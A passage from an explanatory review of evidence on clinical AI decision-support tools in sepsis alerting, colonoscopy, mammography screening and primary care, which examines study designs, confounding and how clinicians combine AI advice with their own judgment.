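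Staff who receive the alerts will notice less of an improvement. With the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged in the four systems had sepsis. At Michigan the share was 13%, compared with 12% for version 1 in 2021. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but the new version caught nearly twice the share of septic patients there, while each alert was not much more likely to be correct. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alerts would have flagged 21% of all visits, and nearly nine in ten of those flags would have been false.

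A hospital also can't copy another's settings. The score needed to catch 60% of septic patients was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Some patients also get sick too fast for the model. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, but 30% of septic patients at Michigan had met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count.

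None of these studies shows that patients live longer because of the model. Dutta and colleagues found a hint of this in only one study, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on version 1. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, so if the alert led staff to record more mild cases, the death rate would have dropped even if the same number of people had died.

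### TREWS and the patients whose alerts were confirmed

The best-known evidence on survival comes from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 who had sepsis and whose alert came before any antibiotics. According to Physician's Weekly, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of about 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without. Patients with prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference in mortality of 4.5 points for patients the system had also marked as high risk.

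All of these patients had an alert. The study compares patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly with those whose alerts were confirmed late, dismissed or left unanswered, and has no group of patients without TREWS. So even if confirming an alert quickly saves lives, the comparison doesn't show how many of those patients would have been treated just as quickly without TREWS. Mirugwe calls the study a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality", which is too strong for a cohort study in which clinicians decided for themselves when to respond.

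A difference of this size could arise even if confirmation had no effect. Suppose 1,000 hypothetical septic patients arrive, half on quiet shifts and half on busy ones. On quiet shifts, 10% die, and staff confirm 80% of alerts in time. On busy shifts, 20% die because all care is slower, and staff confirm only 40% of alerts in time.

| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 400 quiet + 200 busy | 40 + 40 | 13.3% |
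| Not confirmed within three hours | 100 quiet + 300 busy | 10 + 60 | 17.5% |

The promptly confirmed patients do 4.2 points better only because more of them came on quiet shifts. The difference disappears when researchers compare patients from equally busy shifts, but they can do this only if the records show which shifts were busy.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, including how ill they were. In Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, Adams answered the overstretched-team objection by saying that factors of this kind had very little influence on how clinicians responded. That weakens the explanation in the table, but there are others. A patient with fever and low blood pressure looks septic, so a doctor confirms the alert at once and knows what to do. A patient with confusing symptoms gets a slower confirmation, and may also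 be harder to treat once the diagnosis is clear. Much of what makes a patient confusing never reaches the record. The bias could also go the other way, because staff may respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

Adams also cited earlier evidence that rapid treatment of sepsis improves survival, which makes a real benefit plausible, though its size is much less certain. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company set up to sell the technology.

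### How often anyone answers

An alert can affect survival only if clinicians respond to it. Henry and colleagues quote response rates of 6–45% from three earlier publications. These rates cover different systems, and "responding" can mean anything from closing a window to ordering treatment, so the range is not a reliable benchmark for a hospital.

Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 visits for sepsis and raised 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 visits. Clinicians evaluated 73% of the alerts within three hours and 89% eventually, and they confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Much of their effort therefore went into ruling sepsis out. The low number of alerts probably helped keep the response rate high.

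Mirugwe reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. For this figure, Mirugwe cites a comparison of early-warning scores with and without AI, so it needs a better source before anyone relies on it. There is firmer evidence that staff have found the alerts excessive. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan switched them off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had said there were too many. It adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when resources are short.

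Clinicians may have good reason to leave an alert unanswered. If Michigan's nurses had ignored every alert about a patient who was already on antibiotics, their response rate would have looked poor, but those patients would have lost little. Conversely, a clinician who clicks "dismiss" without looking at the patient counts as having responded. The log records only the click and its time, so to find out what came before it, a researcher would have to look for other traces, such as whether anyone took new vital signs or opened the laboratory results.

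### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Records can also show how clinicians perform without an algorithm after they have become used to one. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box around suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

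Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true change could be quite small.

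This resembles the "skilling" effect that Wang and Baiocchi propose to measure by comparing, in the same month, doctors who have just lost the algorithm with doctors who never had it. The Polish study instead compares the same centres at two different times, so anything else that changed in between could have lowered the rate.

The centres recorded 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Doctors who are doing many more examinations may be more tired or hurried. The patients may also have changed in ways not captured by the researchers' adjustments for factors such as age and sex. In the second period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months before. That result could come from less skilled doctors with a helpful tool, or from equally skilled doctors with more work or healthier patients.

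If the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may still be the wrong word. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they probably hadn't forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have developed a habit of waiting for the software's box to appear and searching less actively when there was none. That habit might wear off after a few weeks without the software, while a lost skill would need retraining. A hospital would want to know which it was before deciding, for instance, to schedule regular days without AI. Detection rates don't distinguish between the two explanations, but recordings of where doctors look on the screen might. The study also doesn't cover trainees, who may never acquire the skill if they learn with the software from the start.

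### PRAIM: when radiologists choose their cases

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied records from the German breast screening programme in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (PRAIM). The study followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, it went to a conference for a joint decision. The 119 radiologists could choose to open each examination in the AI software or in their ordinary viewer.

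The software labelled examinations as normal if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. It also had a "safety net" for examinations it rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader had used the AI, and 5.7 per 1,000 when neither had. They also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

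Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, the two groups of women may have differed from the start. Using it mainly for worrying images would have put more cancers in the AI group, regardless of the software's effect. Using it mainly for easy cases would have made its benefit look smaller. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read the images and for the AI's own score, which is a reasonable measure of how suspicious an image looked. But the score would not reflect information unavailable to the software, such as a change since the woman's previous mammogram. Randomised trials of AI in mammography avoid this problem because radiologists do not choose when to use the AI.

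The safety net provides evidence that does not depend on comparing the groups. It appeared only after a radiologist had called an examination clear, so the log shows what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's opinion, information that hospital records usually lack. It triggered in 3,959 examinations. Radiologists accepted the prompt in 1,077, and 204 of those women turned out to have breast cancer. At least one reader had been about to pass each of these 204 mammograms as clear, although the second reader might have caught some of the cancers anyway.

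Radiologists also caught cancers that the software had missed. They sent 8,032 examinations that it had labelled normal to the conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. The software's checks on the radiologists' work found many more cancers.

Nobody yet knows how many cancers both missed. These would show up as tumours diagnosed between screening rounds, and the study did not have that follow-up. Its data also don't show how many of the extra cancers would ever have harmed the women who had them. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and employed some of its authors.

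## Trials in working clinics and hospitals

In the German PRAIM study, radiologists chose when to use the AI. A randomised trial instead assigns the tool by chance, so with enough patients the groups will be similar even in ways that nobody recorded, such as how puzzling the symptoms were. If patients in one group then do better, the tool is probably the reason.

Researchers can assign the tool to patients, clinicians or wards. Assigning it to clinicians or wards limits the carry-over from one patient to the next that can distort a trial randomised by patient, but it makes the results less precise. Patients of the same clinician tend to get similar care, so randomising 100 clinicians who share 10,000 patients provides less information than randomising 10,000 patients individually.

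A trial estimates the combined effect of the software, its threshold, staff training and the rules on who responds. It seldom shows how often the software corrected doctors' mistakes or doctors corrected the software's. In a hypothetical screening trial, doctors might find 60 cancers with AI and 50 without it. The software may have flagged ten cancers that the doctors would have missed. Or it may have flagged 20, while reassuring scores led the doctors to miss ten they would otherwise have found. The trial result would be the same in both cases, so nobody would learn from it that the reassuring scores were causing missed cancers and needed fixing.

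### AI Consult, on request and in the background

A large test of written advice took place in primary care at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship and examines, diagnoses and prescribes alone.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built its tool, AI Consult. In the February 2024 version, clinicians clicked a button to get a language model's comments on their notes. Penda's staff audited 100 cases, rated 85 of the replies 4 or 5 out of 5, and judged none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

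The January 2025 version runs automatically. Each time a clinician completes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a colour-coded result, on average within three seconds. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, though they don't have to change the plan.

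Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also relaxed the rule for missing details of a patient's history, because the red alerts required much longer notes than its clinicians could reasonably write.

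### Fewer errors in the notes

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the background version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not. For clinicians without access, the software ran silently and stored the alerts it would have shown. They report 39,849 visits, although the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579.

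A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult.

| Kind of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Together, the two columns imply that about a third of the visits without AI had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error. These high rates leave plenty of room for improvement, but they depend on what clinicians wrote down. A doctor reading the notes cannot tell whether the clinician never asked a question or asked it and didn't record the answer. History-taking improved most, as one would expect if some of the benefit came from fuller notes.

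In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had these reports for fewer than 40% of visits.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. The raters did not know who had used the tool, so they could hardly have favoured it on purpose, but both organisations had an interest in a good result and a say in how to present it. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. The doctors' figure is safer to rely on, because a model may give higher ratings to notes that a related model helped to shape.

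### What coaching added

During the first month, clinicians with AI Consult mostly worked as they had before. Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. This rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among those for whom the software ran silently.

Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, thought most of them were sound, and began a campaign in March. They told each clinician how their "left in red" rate compared with their colleagues', offered individual coaching, and appointed a respected clinician at each site to promote the tool. The rate then fell substantially, and the reduction in errors grew. The study therefore tested AI Consult together with a management campaign, and a hospital that installed similar software without such a campaign might see much less change.

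OpenAI describes the tool on its website as "keeping clinicians fully in control". Clinicians could reject any alert, but rejecting a bad one still worsened their score from managers. Like an override rate, the "left in red" rate does not distinguish correct rejections from mistaken ones.

The share of visits that set off a red alert in the first place also fell among these clinicians, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes behind the alerts. That is plausible, but missing vital signs were enough to trigger a red alert, so part of the fall could come from clinicians entering blood pressure and temperature more reliably.

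### The trial that followed patients for 14 days

A second trial of AI Consult began at Penda on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended, and focused on patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance while Penda was developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or reporting.

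The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each reported failure without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The adjusted figure favours AI while the raw one does not, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group, while the Pipeline clinic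 supplied 2% and 13%.

Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. Some clinicians in the comparison group may have used AI Consult in the earlier study, and anything they learned from it would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

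The notes improved again. Among 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, clinicians with AI were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) puts this result in its headline. However, the trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics and malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of those comparisons involved few patients, but they give little evidence that better notes meant better care.

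Unlike most trials, this one also looked at how clinicians responded to red alerts. The panel reviewed 1,000 of them and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if they did not fully follow any of the 82 doubtful pieces of advice, they must have departed from good advice, in whole or in part, at least 723 times. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

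The panel judged only 42 of the 1,000 outputs unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, so clinicians in this sample disregarded good advice far more often than bad advice could have misled them. But the review covered only red alerts, so it cannot show how clinicians reacted when the software missed a problem and showed a green tick. Automation bias would be hardest to notice in those visits.

Michigan Public (2026) reports one case in which the tool seems to have helped. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and describes the finding as "something I would have missed on any other day". A missed heart defect might not cause obvious trouble within 14 days, so such a benefit could be missing from the trial's main outcome.

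The trial could also have missed rare harm. Only 31 patients in the main analysis died or were admitted to hospital, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other, and the panel linked none of these events to the tool. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

These results may not apply to hospitals. At Penda, the person who sees the alert also wrote the notes and will prescribe the treatment, so no nurse has to telephone a doctor about it. Hospital patients are sicker, so the same advice could prevent or cause more harm. Hospital doctors also have longer training than clinical officers and may gain less from the advice. Penda's findings about timing and pop-ups probably apply to hospitals better than its effect sizes do.

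### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a breast screening procedure in which an AI system's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every examination. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to the AI procedure after they had been imaged at one of four sites. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

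In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to display the marks only after looking at the unmarked images. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

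Radiologists were deliberately shown the risk score from the start, so their first look was not independent of the software. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, call this a "beneficial bias". They hoped a high score would make radiologists more alert and a low score would make them less inclined to recall healthy women. The risk is that a cancer with a low score is read by only one radiologist, who has reason not to expect cancer.

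| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The 44% is a reduction in readings, not hours, so a hospital will save less time than that if its radiologists spend longer on an examination because of the marks, as those at Urbanside did.

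An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women had shown an increase of only 20% in cancers detected. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the increase grew because radiologists got better at using the software and trusted it more. Subtracting the early figures from the final ones leaves 94 cancers detected with AI and 59 without among roughly the last 26,000 women. But the detection rate without AI was also lower among these women than before, which practice with the software cannot explain, so chance probably contributed to the larger gap.

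The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings is the best test of whether it is safe to let one radiologist read most examinations. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. The result does not establish a reduction, so Lund University overstates it by adding "Fewer missed cancer cases" to the title of its page *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

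Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Most of the difference comes from the additional cancers found at screening. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. The additional cancers were mostly small and invasive, with no increase in the lowest-grade early form, which is somewhat reassuring. Results from later screening rounds would show how many large cancers earlier detection prevents.

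The trial cannot show how many of the 76 the radiologists found because of the marks, the risk score or a more careful look at the riskiest images. The radiologists often overruled the software, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% despite the instruction to recall almost all of them. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that radiologists need to make the final decision, because recalling all of these women would have produced many more false alarms.

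Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that starting requires little more than connecting the software to existing IT systems. But her team also tested a specific way of dividing the work between radiologists and the software. A clinic that bought the software but let each radiologist decide how to use it would be doing something closer to PRAIM.

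### Nurses' worries as a ward alert

CONCERN is an early-warning system for hospital wards that uses nurses' behaviour to identify patients at risk. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient check more often and write more in the record, sometimes before the vital signs change much. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the software turns this pattern into an hourly risk score and shows it to the whole care team. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which describes the model, colleagues rarely look at the comments where nurses record their worries. With paper records, a nurse could flag a worry by putting a coloured sheet at the front of the chart.

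Like Epic's first sepsis model, CONCERN relies on signs that a clinician is already suspicious, but its purpose is to alert colleagues who may not yet share a nurse's worry. A test on stored records that measured only the score's accuracy before clinicians became concerned would miss this purpose.

*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) reported a trial that randomly assigned whole hospital units to use the CONCERN surveillance system or not. NEJM Journal Watch gives results for 74 units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in the CONCERN units also had shorter stays.

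This trial provides stronger evidence than the survival figures for TREWS because it assigned the system to units at random and measured deaths, an objective outcome. The effect is surprisingly large, though, for a score built from what nurses had already entered in the record. The trial covered only two health systems, so a repeat elsewhere would be valuable. The difference in deaths also doesn't show which step in care changed. Doctors might have visited sooner, or nurses might have found it easier to persuade them to come.

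If a system produces extra warnings, the hospital also needs somewhere to send the patients. One aim in the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, was to reduce unplanned transfers to intensive care. Peter Liu, who reviewed the results for the website JournalFeed, hopes to use a similar system but advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity first.

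*A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, an earlier study, had a less encouraging result. It involved 571 patients on eight wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in the United States. The software either sent its alerts to the rapid response team or hid them. Staff moved 17.8% of patients to intensive care when the alerts were sent and 18.2% when they were hidden. The result may have differed from CONCERN's partly because the alerts went to one visiting team, whereas everyone caring for the patient could see the CONCERN score. But the algorithms also differed, and 571 patients are far too few to detect a change in deaths like the one in the CONCERN trial.

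### An accurate tool that doctors stopped opening

SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, is used only when an emergency doctor decides to open it, whereas an alert reaches staff unprompted. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED in the emergency department of a large specialist hospital. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, calls the study a trial and reports that it covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Nothing in Yesil's account suggests that patients were randomly assigned to the units, so this comparison is weaker than the randomised ones.

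Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

Doctors also used the tool less as each shift went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each hour on duty. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

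Yesil blames fatigue for the drop in use. Fatigue could explain the pattern within a shift, but so could a waiting room that fills up during the day. Neither explains why doctors used the tool less in the fourth week than in the first, unless their shifts got longer or busier. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients it was useful for. They were much more likely to open it when consulting radiology, which suggests some were being selective. A fall to 30% would matter little if they skipped the tool only for simple cases, but if they skipped it because they were tired, they went without help when they were most likely to make mistakes.

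### Who saw the output, and what they had to do

| | Who saw the output | When | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, background version | The clinical officer treating the patient | While writing the notes | Read and acknowledge red alerts; yellow ones were optional |
| MASAI | One or two radiologists | Score from the start, marks after a first look | Read every examination, and recall the top 1% unless obviously a false alarm |
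| CONCERN | The whole care team | Every hour | Take the score into account in their own decisions |
| SHAKED | Emergency doctors in one unit | When they opened the tool | Remember to open it |

Making staff look at the output did not ensure that they acted on it. Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before they could continue, yet they did not address nearly a quarter of the alerts in the reviewed sample in their treatment. In MASAI, the score had already sorted the examinations into separate lists, so the hospital did not have to persuade each radiologist to use the software. A radiologist could ignore every mark and still work from those lists.

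Assigning one doctor to straightforward cases and two to difficult ones works for mammograms, which can wait in a list while the hospital decides who will read them. A hospital cannot easily do this in emergency care, where the doctor already has the patient in front of them. But it could have a second person see the highest scores, much as CONCERN shows a nurse's worry to the rest of the team.

Trials could also record more about what the clinician and the algorithm each contributed to a decision. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient before a language model commented on it, and could then revise the plan. Doctors at the clinics examined the same patients and rated both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests provided a further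 check for common conditions. Researchers can compare the two versions to see whether the comments corrected a mistake or introduced one. However, writing a full plan first may make health workers think harder than they would on an ordinary day.

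## Controlled experiments with clinicians

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the cases beforehand, which they can't do in a trial at a working clinic, where they have to take patients as they come. They select X-rays, recordings or written case histories for which they already have an answer, and ask clinicians to judge them on a screen. They can give the same case to many clinicians, or to one clinician both with and without AI.

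Researchers can also make the AI wrong on purpose. If an algorithm is wrong in 2% of cases, an observer in a hospital would have to watch about 500 decisions to see ten errors, and might not recognise them. An experimenter can put ten errors into an hour's work and count how many the clinician catches.

### Radiologists with an AI more accurate than most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), a working paper, reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Most of them worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The cases came from 324 past patients in Stanford's hospital system. The main analysis covers two broad findings on a chest X-ray: a cloudy area in the lungs, and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest. For each finding, the radiologist used a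 slider to give the probability that it was present, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research algorithm trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each finding, based on the image alone. Radiologists saw the X-ray in every experimental condition, either alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

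Agarwal and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment, because a radiologist who reads the same patient twice may remember the first reading.

| Radiologists | What they did |
|---|---|
| 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions |
| 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group | Read 60 patients four times, once in each condition, at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then the same patients with it |

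Most of these chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. The radiologists had both the X-ray and the patient's history. The results held up under several other standards, including one based on the other participants' answers.

On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their own probability estimates were about 18% closer to the AI's, but they were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

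The average combines benefits and harms. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when it gave a middling one. Radiologists who were unsure also did better with AI, but those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse. Extra information should never make an ideal decision-maker worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment incorrectly.

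### How far a second opinion should move a doctor

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability for new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20%, for example, means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common it is among patients with the disease than among patients without it. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

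Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives a 20% chance of disease, and the AI then produces a signal with a likelihood ratio of 6. If the signal is independent of the radiologist's reading, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%.

But the radiologist and the AI used the same X-ray. If a faint shadow contributed to both estimates, the radiologist has already counted part of the AI's evidence. Suppose that, among patients to whom this radiologist would give a 20% chance of disease, the AI's signal is only twice as common in those with the disease as in those without it. The correct odds are then 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the probability is 33%.

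A radiologist can also give the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues describe this with a formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from own reading)

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, b and d both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio used is the one that allows for overlap. Halving b has the same effect as taking the square root of the likelihood ratio.

| How the radiologist treats the AI's signal | Final odds | Probability |
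|---|---|---|
| Full weight, ignoring overlap | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Half weight, ignoring overlap | 0.25 × √6 ≈ 0.61 | 38% |
| Full weight, allowing for overlap (correct) | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Half weight, allowing for overlap | 0.25 × √2 ≈ 0.35 | 26% |

Ignoring overlap makes the estimate too high here and underweighting makes it too low, so a radiologist who makes both mistakes ends up at 38%, only about five points from the correct answer. The errors nearly cancel by luck, and they don't do so in every case.

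For example, if 20% of patients have a finding and the AI gives one patient a 40% probability of having it, that estimate taken alone is evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. But suppose the radiologist had already put the probability at 60%. When patients who look that suspicious to the radiologist do have the finding, the AI usually gives them a probability above 40%, so 40% is mild evidence against it. If the correct likelihood ratio is 0.7, the radiologist should lower the estimate to 51%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own, and gives the AI half weight, would raise it to 71%.

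When the AI in the experiment gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although the correct calculation would have lowered them. Underweighting the AI cannot explain this on its own, because a radiologist who only underweights it still adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough. Any decision that changes because of such an adjustment is an improvement.

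In the best-fitting model, the radiologists ignored overlap and gave the AI a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.87 for their own reading. The exact weights are uncertain because the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and the AI's weight rose to 0.49 in a model where the radiologists accounted for overlap.

The model does help explain why the average benefit was close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how ignoring overlap should affect the radiologist's accuracy. In about 25% of readings, the AI should help even a radiologist who ignores overlap, and there it reduced the average error by 11 percentage points. In 54%, the predicted effect was unclear, and the error rose by three points. In the other 22%, ignoring overlap should push the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the error rose by four points. Weighted by each group's share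 of readings, these changes average almost zero.

### Giving a case to the radiologist or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's probability for each case to calculate whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with AI should read it. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lung, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability. If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, it would be best for them to read many more cases with the AI's help.

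The calculation covers one finding at a time, but a hospital saves the $10 only if nobody needs to look at the X-ray for any other reason. Accuracy is also only part of the case for removing the radiologist. The participants had seen just 50 examples of the AI's output before they started. Radiologists with months of practice, and some feedback on when the AI is right, might be better at combining its output with their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues call for longer studies of training and experience.

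Other studies have also found disappointing results for the combination. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human-AI teams did better than both the human and the AI working separately.

Cardiologists also underweighted AI advice in a small 2026 study of heart ultrasound, *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*. Five cardiologists read 200 scans, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The AI assigned a high probability of severe narrowing to every severe case. The cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate for severe narrowing was 20.6% without the AI and only slightly lower with it. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease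 in which the pressure difference across the valve is deceptively low, and these errors persisted even though the AI had indicated the right diagnosis. The cardiologists did become faster and more consistent with the AI.

### A heart-sound AI that gradually failed

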